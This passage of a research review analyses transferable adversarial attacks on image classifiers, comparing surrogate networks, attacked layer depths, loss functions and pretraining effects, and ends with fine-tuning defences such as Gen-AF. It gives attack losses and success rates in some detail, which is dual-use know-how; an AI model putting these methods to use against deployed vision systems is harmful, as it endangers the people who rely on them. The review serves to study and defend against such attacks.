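| CIFAR-100 | 74.27% | 32.37% | 22.47% |
| STL-10 | 77.59% | 72.91% | 69.45% |
| SVHN | 96.03% | 92.17% | 90.44% |

The third column shows results for the generator of Naseer and colleagues, trained with their relativistic loss on the same surrogate and images. The feature-level attack lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 51.80 points, compared with 41.90 for the attack on final scores, so moving the loss to a middle layer increased the drop by about 10 points.

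The benefit also depended on the surrogate and on the kind of victim.

| Surrogate | Broad categories, final scores | Broad categories, middle layer | Birds, cars and aircraft, final scores | Birds, cars and aircraft, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.97% | 59.94% | 69.94% | 51.07% |
| VGG-19 | 74.30% | 59.93% | 63.64% | 58.71% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.92% | 64.59% | 57.36% | 47.08% |
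| DenseNet-169 | 65.14% | 66.73% | 61.91% | 29.23% |

*Mean accuracy after attack, from Zhang and colleagues. Mean clean accuracy was 85.42% for the broad categories and 90.85% for the others.*

Attacking the middle layer was more effective for birds, cars and aircraft with every surrogate, by 5 to 33 points. For the broad categories, it had almost no advantage with ResNet-152 and a small disadvantage with DenseNet-169. Training five more VGG-16 generators from different random starting points changed the results by only a point or two, so chance in training does not explain the larger gaps.

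This pattern doesn't fit the early-layer explanation well. If middle features work better because late ones are too specific to ImageNet, their advantage should grow as the victim's domain becomes more distant from ImageNet. But the advantage was largest for photographs of birds, cars and aircraft. Many of these resemble ImageNet pictures, and their classifiers had been pretrained on ImageNet. For digits, every attack was so weak that the choice of layer could make little difference.

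An attack on the surrogate's final scores can also be strong if networks share early features, because a loss on those scores can exploit features at any depth. Comparing losses at different depths shows which loss is best for training the generator, but not which layers of the victim the attack disrupts.

Some of the differences between surrogates come from how similar their architecture is to the victim's. DenseNet-169 was the best surrogate for the birds, cars and aircraft, where the victims are all built on ResNet-type designs. It was the worst for the broad categories, where the two VGG networks did best. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) describes the CIFAR victims as VGG-like and finds that the VGG-19 version of BIA still works better on them than a transformer surrogate.

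The victim's architecture also mattered within a single domain. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, accuracy on car models fell to 9.58% for a ResNet-50 but only to 49.06% for an SE-ResNet-101, although both were trained on the same labelled photographs.

A feature-level loss doesn't guarantee good transfer. Zhang and colleagues also tested dispersion reduction, an older attack that tries to make a feature map as uniform as possible. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the bird, car and aircraft classifiers had a mean accuracy of 86.25% under dispersion reduction and 84.30% under an ordinary attack on the labels. Both attacks optimised each image separately.

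### What the two modules and combined surrogates added

For the broad categories, random normalisation was the more useful module. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, it lowered their mean accuracy from 66.73% to 62.85%, and digit accuracy from 86.12% to 81.54%. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the victims for broad categories rescale pixels with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, while the ImageNet networks use a standard deviation of about 0.225. Some of those victims' resistance may therefore come from how they prepare images rather than from different features.

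Attention improved the attack only a little on the broad categories, but it helped more than normalisation on birds, cars and aircraft. Averaged over the four surrogates, attention lowered accuracy from 46.52% to 36.42%, while normalisation lowered it to 39.33%. The lowest single accuracy was 20.75%, again with DenseNet-169.

Zhang and colleagues also trained one generator against all four surrogates at once and found that it clearly outperformed one trained against VGG-16 alone. The combined generator was no better than one trained against DenseNet-169 alone on the victims they tested for birds, cars and aircraft. For example, the combined attack reduced the SENet-154 aircraft classifier's accuracy to 36.87%, while the DenseNet-169 attack reduced it to 27.84%. Choosing the right surrogate could therefore matter more than using several.

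### Moving the attack from early to late layers

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the role of depth. For each of the four surrogates, they trained generators against shallow to deep layers, keeping the loss, the generators' training images and the budget fixed. Attacks on shallow and middle layers generally transferred better to other domains, while attacks on deep layers transferred better to other ImageNet classifiers.

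In ResNet-152, the best layer depended on the victims:

| Layer attacked | Convolutional layers up to that point | Where it worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2_3 | 10 of 151 | Broad categories |
| Conv3_8 | 34 of 151 | Birds, cars and aircraft |
| Conv5_3 | 151 of 151 | Other ImageNet classifiers |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that low-level features are more similar across domains and that high-level features are more specific to one domain. Their results are consistent with this. Attacks on late layers worked better within ImageNet, which shows that late layers were not simply harder to attack.

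Image size could also explain the preference for shallow layers in the broad categories. A value at Conv2_3 depends on a patch of the image 35 pixels wide, and one at Conv3_8 on a patch more than 150 pixels wide. CIFAR and SVHN images are only 32 pixels wide, so a generator trained against Conv3_8 may learn patterns too large to fit in them, whatever the images contain. Zhang and colleagues note that low resolution may widen the gap between these datasets and ImageNet, but their sweep doesn't separate the effect of image size from that of domain.

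Nakka and Salzmann tested about five blocks of layers in each surrogate and found that middle layers worked best. The best layer did not depend on the victim, so an attacker could choose it once and reuse it, even against object detectors. Late layers worked well on the surrogate but transferred poorly to other architectures and data.

That last finding seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' result that attacks on deep layers transfer better within ImageNet. Part of the disagreement may be about where the middle of a network is. Nakka and Salzmann attacked "layer3" of ResNet-152. In PyTorch, the software library that supplied their networks, this name refers to the third of four stages, which ends after 142 of the 151 convolutional layers. If they used the name the same way, their "mid-level" layer is much deeper than Conv3_8. Both studies would then favour a fairly deep layer of ResNet-152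 for attacks on ImageNet classifiers and disagree only about the final stage.

Newer work still favours attacking intermediate layers over final scores. In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues found that intermediate layers consistently worked better for targeted attacks, and attributed this to semantic information that different architectures share. They compared transfer between architectures, so their results don't show which layer transfers best to another domain.

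### Why the first layers are poor targets

Nakka and Salzmann trained generators to disturb the bottom layers, whose filters respond to horizontal and vertical stripes, and found that these attacks needed a larger perturbation budget. Under the simplest version of the early-layer explanation, however, the first layer should be the best one to attack, because photograph classifiers share its features most reliably.

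A likely reason is that an early feature depends on very few pixels. In VGG-16, each first-layer filter covers a 3×3-pixel patch, or 27 values across the three colour channels. A value in layer conv4-1 depends on a 60×60-pixel patch, or 10,800 values. The advantage of an aligned perturbation over random changes grows as the square root of the number of values, so it is a factor of about 5 for the first layer and about 104 for conv4-1.

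The second figure is only a rough guide, since conv4-1 is not a single filter acting on pixels and does not depend on them linearly or equally. But a deeper feature does give the attacker more pixels to coordinate within the same budget. The strength of an attack depends both on how widely networks share a feature and on how far a small perturbation can move it. Deeper features are less widely shared but easier to move, so the best layer to attack can be in the middle of the network.

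On this reasoning, shared features still matter, but the textures found by middle layers may matter more than edges. Edge detectors may contribute little to an attack within the usual budget, even if nearly all photograph classifiers have them. Fewer classifiers may share the texture features, but those features may be much easier to disturb.

### "Low-level" and "mid-level" layers

In VGG-16, the disagreement is over names, because the two attacks target layers only one convolution apart. Zhang and colleagues attack the third pooling layer, whose features they call low-level. That layer feeds directly into conv4-1, which Nakka and Salzmann attack and call mid-level.

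The two attacks are also about equally strong. *NAT* tested both VGG-16 generators on the same nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers. Mean accuracy fell to 50.93% under the attack on the pooling layer and 50.06% under the attack on conv4-1. Results for individual classifiers differed more, by up to 14 points, as one might expect with different losses.

Both layers come well after the first two layers of AlexNet, the only ones that Yosinski and colleagues could freeze without losing accuracy. Their 2014 study therefore weakly supports choosing the third pooling layer of VGG-16, even though Zhang and colleagues cite it for that purpose.

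Counting layers exaggerates the difference, however, because AlexNet starts with much larger filters. A value in AlexNet's second layer depends on a patch 51 pixels wide, compared with 44 pixels for VGG-16's third pooling layer and 60 for conv4-1. VGG-16 uses more layers to cover a similar area, and each layer allows more complex features. The 2014 results don't show whether those extra layers make the features more specific.

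AlexNet's third to fifth layers may also have been fairly general, since broken co-adaptation caused most of the performance loss at those layers in the random-halves experiment. Nakka and Salzmann report more direct evidence in their supplement. They compared networks at the layers they attacked, using a similarity index of the kind Neyshabur and colleagues applied to X-ray networks, and typically found values above 0.75. We can't tell from either result whether a digit classifier has the same middle-layer features as a photograph classifier.

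### An X-ray surrogate attacked in the middle

In the earlier experiments with an X-ray surrogate, the attacks used the surrogate's final scores and transferred weakly. Nakka and Salzmann repeated the experiments with their feature-level loss and a perturbation budget of 10. Their attack fooled five ImageNet classifiers on 68.5% of images, averaged over generators trained on comics, paintings or X-rays, and on 60.4% when the generator was trained only on X-rays.

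These rates are far above what noise is likely to produce. The attack developed on X-rays changed DenseNet-121's label on 65.0% of images, while Naseer and colleagues had measured 17.05% for Gaussian noise with the same perturbation budget. This is strong evidence that an X-ray classifier and photograph classifiers can share features that an attacker can disturb. The surrogate was probably the ChexNet that Naseer and colleagues used. That model started from ImageNet weights, so it may have inherited some of those features.

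The data also show separately what changes with the surrogate's domain, the practice images and the layer.

| Practice images | ImageNet surrogate, final scores | ImageNet surrogate, middle layer | X-ray surrogate, final scores | X-ray surrogate, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics | 89.1% | 91.0% | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| Paintings | 73.2% | 88.7% | 66.6% | 68.9% |
| X-rays | 37.9% | 50.6% | 37.6% | 59.2% |

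*Mean fooling rates on ImageNet versions of VGG-16, ResNet-152, Inception-v3 and SqueezeNet, calculated from Nakka and Salzmann. Both surrogates are DenseNet-121 networks. The comics and paintings rows use the larger of the available practice sets.*

The attack on final scores in this table is an older method that maximises ordinary cross-entropy. With the X-ray surrogate, it did better than the relativistic loss to which Naseer and colleagues had attributed their cross-domain results, so that loss can't be what makes transfer from X-rays possible. Over all the practice sets, ordinary cross-entropy averaged 59.0% and the relativistic loss 50.0%.

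Attacking a middle layer helped in every combination, but the gain varied from about 2 to 22 points. It was largest when both the surrogate and the practice images came from the X-ray domain, as expected if middle features transfer and final scores don't. But with paintings as practice images, attacking the X-ray classifier's final scores worked almost as well as attacking its middle layer.

Which surrogate worked better depended on the generator's training images. When the generator was trained on X-rays, the X-ray surrogate was better at the middle layer, but when it was trained on comics or paintings, the ImageNet surrogate was better by about 20 points. An X-ray may activate only a few of an ImageNet network's texture channels, leaving the generator little to disturb. Nakka and Salzmann found some support for this in DenseNet-121, where the channels most active on ImageNet overlapped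 more with those most active on paintings than with those most active on X-rays.

The comparison between the two surrogates is weakened because the attacks may have used different depths. Nakka and Salzmann call the attacked layer "denseblock8" in the ImageNet network and "dense-block12" in the X-ray network. DenseNet-121 has only four dense blocks, so these numbers refer to something else, and the layers' exact positions are uncertain.

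### A surrogate trained only on birds

Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer from a narrower domain, bird photographs. Their surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained to distinguish bird species, and they trained the generator on 5,794 bird pictures.

| Victims | Clean accuracy | Final scores attacked | Feature-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.78% | 83.61% | 82.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.27% | 54.83% | 54.57% |
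| SVHN | 96.03% | 91.81% | 91.67% |
| Cars, mean of two classifiers | 93.17% | 74.37% | 68.25% |
| Aircraft, mean of two classifiers | 91.99% | 71.17% | 57.90% |
| ImageNet, mean of seven classifiers | 74.17% | 50.99% | 44.15% |

The attack lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by about 11 points. Attacks built on an ImageNet ResNet-152 had lowered it by 28 points, and those built on VGG-16 by more than 36. Attacking features instead of final scores made almost no difference for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or the digits. It clearly helped only for cars, aircraft and ImageNet, whose pictures are closer in size and detail to the bird photographs.

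The bird surrogate did noticeably worse than the ImageNet one, which suggests that the middle features of photograph classifiers are not fully general. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the small dataset and recommend training on something as large as ImageNet. But the variety of the training images may matter more than their number. Nakka and Salzmann found that generators trained on ImageNet improved little beyond about 5,000 images, and 5,000 ImageNet photographs contain far more varied textures than 5,000 photographs of birds.

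The bird surrogate may also have learned a narrower set of features. Testing this would require training a generator on ImageNet images against a bird surrogate, which would change the surrogate's domain but not the generator's training images.

### Differences between channels in one layer

All these comparisons treat a layer as a unit, but its channels may differ in how widely other networks share them. *NAT* tests this in VGG-16 by attacking one channel at a time in conv4-1, which has 512. For channel j, the generator maximises

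‖fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′)‖²,

where fⱼ is that channel's feature map. The paper calls each channel a neuron.

The idea came from examining the effects of the whole-layer loss. Under the squared-distance attack, one channel changed greatly and a few others moderately, while 424 of the 512 (83%) stayed largely unaffected. The most disturbed channels all responded to similar circular textures, which the generator had learned to add to every image. This fits how a squared loss favours a few large changes.

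Fully training 512 generators would have taken too much compute, so *NAT* first trained each for 15 minutes on about 3% of ImageNet. It then ranked them by how well they fooled a separate ImageNet network, DenseNet-121, and fully trained the best 40. With one query, the top-ranked generator lowered the mean accuracy of the bird, car and aircraft classifiers to 40.94%, about 10 points lower than either whole-layer attack from the same surrogate. With ten queries, counting an attack as successful if any of the ten generators fooled the classifier, accuracy fell to 17.97%.

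The single-query gain varied by victim. For birds, accuracy on the SENet-154 victim fell to 37.64%, compared with 52.57% under the older squared-distance attack. On the ResNet-50 victim, the squared-distance attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 23.56%, compared with 36.52% under the newer attack. Changing the surrogate affected mean accuracy even more than the choice of channel did. The basic cosine attack from DenseNet-169, which also needs only one query, had already reduced mean accuracy to 29.23% on the same kinds of victims.

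The results within ImageNet show how much channels at the same depth can differ. An attack on channel 391 fooled ResNet-152 on 94.28% of images, while an attack on channel 241 fooled it on 66.70%. Both generators were trained with the same surrogate, layer, loss and budget. The attack on channel 241 produces a pattern that closely resembles those of the two whole-layer attacks, and the squared-distance attack fooled ResNet-152 at a similar rate, 68.5%.

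After the short training runs, all the generators fooled VGG-16 at high rates, but some transferred to DenseNet-121 much better than others. The channels therefore differ mainly in how well attacks on them transfer, and less in how easy they are to disturb in the surrogate. Averaging over a whole layer hides this difference. *NAT* studied only a single layer because of the computation that training required, so it doesn't show whether the most transferable channels are more common near the input.

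### Victims trained from random weights

Most of these experiments don't show whether a surrogate and its victim learned similar features separately or inherited them from the same pretrained network. In *CDTA* (2023), Li, Wu and colleagues ruled out inheritance from ImageNet by training all 16 victims from random weights. The victims classified comic books, flowers, birds or food, with four architectures for each subject.

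The surrogate was a ResNet-50 that had learned from ImageNet without labels, by producing similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. The attack optimises each image separately. It increases

Σ ‖h_l(x′) − h_l(x)‖ ÷ ‖h_l(x)‖ − cos(h(x), h(x′)),

where h_l is the output of one of the network's first three groups of blocks, h is its final output, and the sum covers the three groups. Dividing by the size of the clean features keeps a layer with large activations from dominating.

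With a budget of 16, the mean success rate was 94.2% on food, 83.8% on comics and 81.6% on birds, but only 27.8% on flowers. The experiment had no noise control, but an ordinary attack from an ImageNet ResNet-50 reached 44.7%, 35.2%, 18.3% and 16.8% on the same four sets. Transfer can therefore be strong without inherited ImageNet weights. The attack disturbs early, middle and late layers together, so the results do not establish which of them the networks have in common.

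Li and colleagues also tested the two older generator attacks, with results that reverse the earlier ranking:

| Attack | Comics | Flowers | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores, relativistic loss | 74.4% | 21.3% | 57.4% | 88.5% |
| Middle layer, with attention | 67.6% | 19.0% | 41.3% | 83.5% |
| Middle layer, with random normalisation | 61.8% | 17.8% | 42.5% | 82.7% |

*Mean attack success rates; higher means a stronger attack.*

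The attack on final scores was stronger on all four sets. On birds, it beat both middle-layer attacks by about 15 points, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found that attacking the middle layer worked much better against bird classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. The lack of pretraining may explain the difference, but Li and colleagues also used a larger budget and blurred the generators' output, which could have weakened the middle-layer attacks more if they relied on finer textures.

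How the surrogate was trained had a larger effect than either choice of loss. Li and colleagues ran their attack on three versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, using the same layers each time. On bird images, the attack succeeded about 65% of the time when the surrogate was an ordinary classifier and 18% when it was trained with a standard label-free method. Success rose to 82% when they modified that method by dropping some colour alterations and filtering out fine detail during training. They suspect that the standard method leaves a network with an unbalanced reliance on shape and texture. Features at the same depth therefore differed greatly in how useful they were for attacking other domains.

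## Victims fine-tuned from the surrogate's own weights

The victims in *CDTA* started from random weights, but engineers often download a public pretrained network and fine-tune it for their own task. An attacker can download the same network and use it as the surrogate. *Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2019) calls the public network the teacher and the fine-tuned network the student. The attacker can read the teacher's weights but not the student's. The student contains the teacher's layers, either frozen or slightly changed.

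The early-layer explanation is most straightforward when the victim is fine-tuned from the surrogate's weights, because it doesn't require assuming that separately trained networks learn similar features. If the victim's first layers are frozen copies of the surrogate's, a perturbation shifts the early features of both networks in exactly the same way. Whether the attack transfers then depends only on whether the later layers preserve the shift and whether it is large enough to change the label.

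Fine-tuning weakens this only a little if it barely changes the first layer. Suppose it changes the first layer's weights from W to W + ΔW. The perturbation δ then shifts the victim's filter sums by

(W + ΔW)δ = Wδ + ΔWδ.

The attacker chose δ to make Wδ large, while ΔW is small and has no special relation to δ. In the earlier example, where the filter had 100 weights of +1 or −1, the attack raised the surrogate's feature by 5. If fine-tuning moves each weight by at most 0.1, the same attack raises the victim's feature by at least 4.5. It raised the feature by only 3 when the victim's filter was trained separately and had a correlation of 0.6 with the surrogate's.

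Results for victims fine-tuned from the surrogate's weights must be kept separate from those for independently trained victims. If an attack fools both the surrogate and a victim that copied its features, that doesn't show that an X-ray network trained from random weights would develop the same features. A fine-tuned victim also inherits the surrogate's middle and late layers, so a successful attack may not depend on the early ones.

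### Networks with every convolutional layer frozen

*Headless Horseman* (2020) attacks a network much like those in the 2014 study, but with all the convolutional layers copied and frozen. The victim is an ImageNet ResNet with a new final layer trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. The attacker knows the frozen layers but not the new final layer or its labels. The attack therefore picks a class that the original ImageNet classifier ranks highly for the image, then changes the pixels to push that classifier's prediction towards the class.

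With a budget of 8, the attack raised the victim's error from 22.10% to 66.19%. Gaussian noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44.38%, so about half of the increase required no knowledge of the shared layers. The attack also works through ImageNet's final scores, so it could exploit shared features at any depth.

In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of training a ResNet-18 on each of seven datasets. They trained one network from random weights. The other two started from ImageNet weights, and they trained only a new classifier in one and fine-tuned every layer in the other. They made the seventh dataset themselves from the 26 letters of the alphabet, with random shifts and noise.

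| Victim's dataset | Random weights | Frozen ImageNet layers | Fine-tuned ImageNet layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 60.62% → 40.23% | 86.45% → 3.38% | 89.78% → 15.70% |
| Car models | 74.54% → 53.61% | 41.90% → 0.12% | 81.25% → 18.57% |
| Food | 74.52% → 28.24% | 58.59% → 0.74% | 78.93% → 22.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44% → 57.33% | 78.48% → 0.00% | 95.54% → 1.34% |
| Letters | 100.00% → 99.92% | 59.60% → 0.00% | 99.94% → 2.90% |

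*Accuracy before and after a ten-step attack with full access to the victim.*

Pretraining did not improve accuracy on the letters, and it made a classifier that had been almost impossible to fool very easy to fool. On every dataset, freezing the layers left the networks more vulnerable than fine-tuning them did. But these attacks used each victim's own gradients, so the table measures how fragile the networks are, not how well attacks transfer to them.

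Neither study varies the number of frozen layers. Attacking every network in the 2014 series, which have from one to seven copied layers, would show how much of the vulnerability comes from copying the first two.

### Fine-tuned and independently trained victims

Zhang, Sang and colleagues also tested transfer by computing a universal perturbation on the ImageNet network and applying it to the fine-tuned victims and to those trained from random weights. The perturbation clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but had little effect on the others. The dataset, architecture and perturbation were the same for both kinds of victim, so the difference must come from the starting weights.

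Part of the effect may be that the fine-tuned networks are more fragile in general, since the networks trained from random weights also withstood attacks on their own gradients better. But in the letter experiment, a universal perturbation computed on the finished fine-tuned network already worked at a very high rate near the start of fine-tuning. The network had seen few letters by then, so it probably inherited the weakness from its ImageNet training.

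In an earlier paper, *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) used small digit-recognition networks to compare a victim fine-tuned from the surrogate with one that only shares an ancestor with it. In one experiment, they trained the surrogate on handwritten digits from MNIST and the victim on those from USPS. They trained the pair in three ways and attacked the victim with one-step perturbations from the surrogate.

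| How the two networks started | Victim's accuracy after attack |
|---|---|
| Separately, from random weights | Above 80% |
| Both from a network trained on house numbers | 70.59% |
| Victim from the finished surrogate | 17.53% |

*Results at a budget of 0.125, with pixel values rescaled to between −1 and 1, counting only images that the victim had labelled correctly.*

Fine-tuning the victim from the surrogate had a much larger effect than sharing an ancestor. But this victim had only 74 training images and the same ten labels as the surrogate, so fine-tuning may have left it nearly a copy of the surrogate, including the final layer.

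A common ancestor didn't always help the attacker. Zhang, Song and colleagues also measured transfer as

γ = (accuracy under the borrowed attack − accuracy under the victim's own attack) ÷ accuracy under the victim's own attack,

where a lower value means better transfer. For a surrogate trained on house numbers and a victim trained on synthetic coloured digits, γ was higher when both had started from a handwritten-digit network than when they had trained separately. The researchers suggest that handwritten digits were too different from the other two domains.

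They also found that fine-tuning made networks harder to attack with full access, the opposite of the ImageNet result. An MNIST network fine-tuned from a house-number network had 84.96% accuracy under a one-step attack, compared with 50.86% for one trained from random weights. The results could differ because of the distance between domains. Zhang, Sang and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks generally lost more accuracy under attack the more their images differed from ImageNet's, and two collections of digits are relatively similar. With only 600 MNIST training images, the network trained from random weights may also have been unusually fragile.

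### An attack on the first layers

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, designed an attack specifically for fine-tuned victims. They began by measuring how far fine-tuning moves each layer. If W is the layer's weights before fine-tuning and W′ its weights afterwards, the change is

‖W′ − W‖ = √(sum of the squared changes in all the layer's weights).

They rescaled the results to between 0 and 1. The change grew towards the output in ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. The measure may exaggerate the trend in the ResNets because their later layers have more weights, and a layer with four times as many weights gets twice the score even if each weight moves equally far. The transformer's blocks are all the same size, so its result is better evidence.

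Ban and Dong therefore aimed their attack at the first block. They search for one fixed pattern δ that minimises

Loss(δ) = −average over x of ‖f₁(x + δ)‖²,

where x is an ImageNet picture and f₁ the output of the first block. This makes the activations as large as possible, whereas Nakka and Salzmann maximise their distance from the clean activations. A second version adds the same term for the second block. A third version instead adds

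−λ × average over n of ‖f₁(n + δ)‖²,

where n is random noise with varying brightness and contrast and λ sets the weight of this term. The noise is meant to keep the pattern from depending too closely on ImageNet's pixel statistics.

The victims were versions of each network fine-tuned on ten datasets: car models, pet breeds, food, textures, aircraft, birds, house-number digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. The attacker used no images from these datasets. The perturbation budget was 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, or 12.75 on a scale of 0 to 255. Ban and Dong count every error on the perturbed images as a success, although the victims' error on clean images already averaged about 12% to 14%.

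| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original universal perturbation | 55.16% | 43.86% | 55.16% |
| Best earlier attack | 69.28% | 59.34% | 77.69% |
| First block | 71.16% | 66.89% | 94.00% |
| First two blocks | 72.64% | 71.90% | 94.42% |
| First block with noise images | 77.80% | 72.20% | 95.30% |

*Mean success rates over the ten datasets from Ban and Dong, with two of their averages recalculated from the individual results.*

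Even the basic first-block attack beat every earlier attack on all three networks. On ResNet-50, it beat the best attack that targets final scores by only 2 points. On the transformer, it had a 16-point lead over the best earlier attack, a version of Fast Feature Fool, which also targets features.

The averages also combine very different results. The strongest version fooled the ResNet-101 victims on 94.24% of car pictures and 94.99% of pet pictures, but only 14.60% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 11.40% of digits. All these victims had inherited the same early layers, so inheritance alone isn't enough to make an attack succeed, even when the attack targets those layers directly.

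Ban and Dong divided each network into five blocks and attacked each block separately. Attacks on the fine-tuned victims were stronger when the block was closer to the input. On ImageNet, the middle blocks were the best targets, as Nakka and Salzmann had found. Both results fit a trade-off between how widely networks share a feature and how easily an attacker can change it. Fine-tuning changes the middle layers more than the first ones, which makes the early layers relatively better targets. In a related test on ResNet-50, adding the last three blocks to the loss with a heavy weight lowered the mean success rate from 72.64% to 62.44%.

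On ResNet-101, the basic version of Ban and Dong's attack succeeded on only 37.44% of pictures from ImageNet, where they computed it, but on about 67% of pictures from the ten new datasets. The original universal perturbation succeeded on 88.14% and 43.86%, respectively. Ban and Dong attribute this difference to how similar an attack's gradients are from one picture to the next. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 for their attack and 0.002 for the original universal perturbation. If ImageNet pictures all push the perturbation in much the same direction, pictures of cars or pets may do so too.

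The measurements of the other attacks give this explanation little support. The best earlier attack on ResNet-101 had the lowest gradient similarity of all, at 0.0008. Among the seven earlier attacks compared, those with higher gradient similarity were not more successful against the fine-tuned victims.

Another finding counts against the idea that victims fail because they remain close to the surrogate. After five passes through the STL-10 training images, one victim was 95.38% accurate on clean images and 55.02% accurate under attack. By the nineteenth pass, its clean accuracy had risen by 1.63 points, but its accuracy under attack had fallen to 28.96%. The extra training should have moved its weights further from the surrogate's, yet the surrogate's perturbation became more effective. The later layers may have come to depend more on the features that the attack disturbs.

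### How pretraining changes the vulnerable depth

In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the first layers are good targets only after some kinds of pretraining. They studied 12-layer vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet in three ways. MAE trains the network to reconstruct hidden parts of a picture, DINO trains it without labels to give matching outputs for different views of a picture, and AugReg is ordinary training with labels.

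Their attack makes a separate perturbation for each picture, with a budget of 10. A transformer layer represents the picture as a list of tokens, each a vector that mainly describes one patch. For layer k, the attack minimises the average cosine similarity between clean and altered tokens,

S_k = (1/T) Σ cos(f_k(x)_t, f_k(x′)_t),

where T is the number of tokens and the sum runs over every token t. In tests with CIFAR-10 victims, layers where the attack reached a lower S_k also gave higher success rates. The attacker can therefore choose a layer without seeing the victim.

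The procedure starts with the first layer. If the similarity falls below 0.25, it stops. Otherwise it attacks all layers from the fourth to the last together, picks the four with the lowest similarity, and builds a new perturbation against those four.

| Pretraining | Easiest layers to disturb | Ban and Dong's attack | Attack on chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1 to 3 | 94.74% | 94.77% |
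| DINO | 7 to 9 | 23.02% | 88.13% |
| AugReg | 11 and 12 | 34.39% | 96.44% |

*Mean error of fully fine-tuned victims on ten datasets.*

The two attacks were equally strong against MAE networks, the kind of transformer Ban and Dong used in their main experiments. Against DINO networks, Ban and Dong's attack barely worked on some datasets, leaving the victim's total error at 4.17% on STL-10 and 5.38% on digits. Part of its disadvantage comes from using one fixed pattern for every picture, which is harder than perturbing each picture separately. But the same method succeeded against MAE networks, so the fixed pattern can't explain the large differences between types of pretraining.

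Zheng and colleagues suggest that MAE makes shallow features especially important because later layers build the reconstruction from them. DINO and AugReg focus more on grouping images by their deep features. All the victims had inherited their first layers from the surrogate, yet attacking those layers often failed. In terms of the original argument, the features were shared, but the disturbance was too small or didn't survive the later layers.

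The attacks succeeded more often when fine-tuning kept more of the original weights. LoRA and AdaptFormer freeze the pretrained weights and train small added components. For the DINO networks, the mean success rate of Ban and Dong's attack rose from 23.02% with full fine-tuning to 48.65% with LoRA and 56.65% with AdaptFormer. The rate for the attack on chosen layers rose from 88.13% to 94.32% with LoRA and 95.90% with AdaptFormer.

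### Protecting a victim during fine-tuning

Adversarial training adds perturbed images to the training set so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Its benefit can be limited to the layers that the training attack disturbs. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned an AugReg network on CIFAR-10 using Ban and Dong's perturbations, it reached 97.89% accuracy under Ban and Dong's attack but only 26.25% under Zheng's. Training on Zheng's perturbations instead gave 90.52% under Ban and Dong's attack and 87.75% under Zheng's, but lowered clean accuracy by about 7 points.

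Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, developed a two-stage defence called Gen-AF. The first stage is adversarial training with a learning rate 50 times lower for the pretrained layers than for the new classifier, which limits how much pretrained knowledge the network loses. An extra loss term keeps the feature-space distances between perturbed images close to those between the clean ones. The second stage measures how much each layer contributes to robustness, freezes the most important layers and fine-tunes the least important 20% on clean images.

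They tested it on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet without labels and fine-tuned on STL-10. The budget was 10.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Ban and Dong's attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training | 50.79% | 50.59% |
| Gen-AF | 68.69% | 65.48% |

Gen-AF was nearly 15 points more accurate than TRADES under attack, mainly because it was more accurate on clean images. The attack lowered Gen-AF's accuracy by 3.2 points and TRADES's by only 0.2. Gen-AF also had higher clean accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, which reached 62.81%.

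The protection was less reliable with other pretrained networks. One network was pretrained on CIFAR-10 with NNCLR, a label-free method. After Gen-AF, it had a clean accuracy of 84.40% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet, but Ban and Dong's attack reduced its accuracy to 14.20%.

Zhou and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the final layer alone, but the attacks still changed the label on more than half of the images on average. This would be expected if the weakness lies in the inherited layers, which this method leaves unchanged.

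### Shared ancestry in the cross-domain benchmarks

Several studies described as cross-domain use networks that began with ImageNet weights. If starting from these weights helps attacks transfer, the studies' results could overstate how much separately trained networks have in common.

| Networks outside ImageNet | Starting weights | Relation to the other network in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, car and aircraft victims in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* | ImageNet | Different architectures, so different weights |
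| ChexNet, the X-ray surrogate | ImageNet | Possibly the same starting weights as the DenseNet-121 victim |
| CIFAR, STL-10 and digit victims in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* | Probably random | No known shared weights |
| Places victims of Fast Feature Fool | Uncertain | Same or similar architecture, so shared weights are possible |
| All victims in *CDTA* | Random | None |

The bird, car and aircraft victims didn't start from the surrogates' weights, because the surrogates were VGG, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 networks and the victims had different architectures. But the surrogates and these victims were all trained on ImageNet before the victims were fine-tuned on their own datasets. The attack may therefore be partly ordinary transfer between ImageNet networks that still works after the victim is fine-tuned. The CIFAR, STL-10 and digit victims are less likely to have been pretrained on ImageNet,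 because they rescale pixels differently from ImageNet networks.

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) compared pairs of medical networks that both started from ImageNet weights with pairs that both started from random weights. The networks detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, disease in chest X-rays, or breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes in tissue slides. Pretraining could greatly increase transfer, even between different architectures, which shared a pretraining dataset but can't have started from the same weights.

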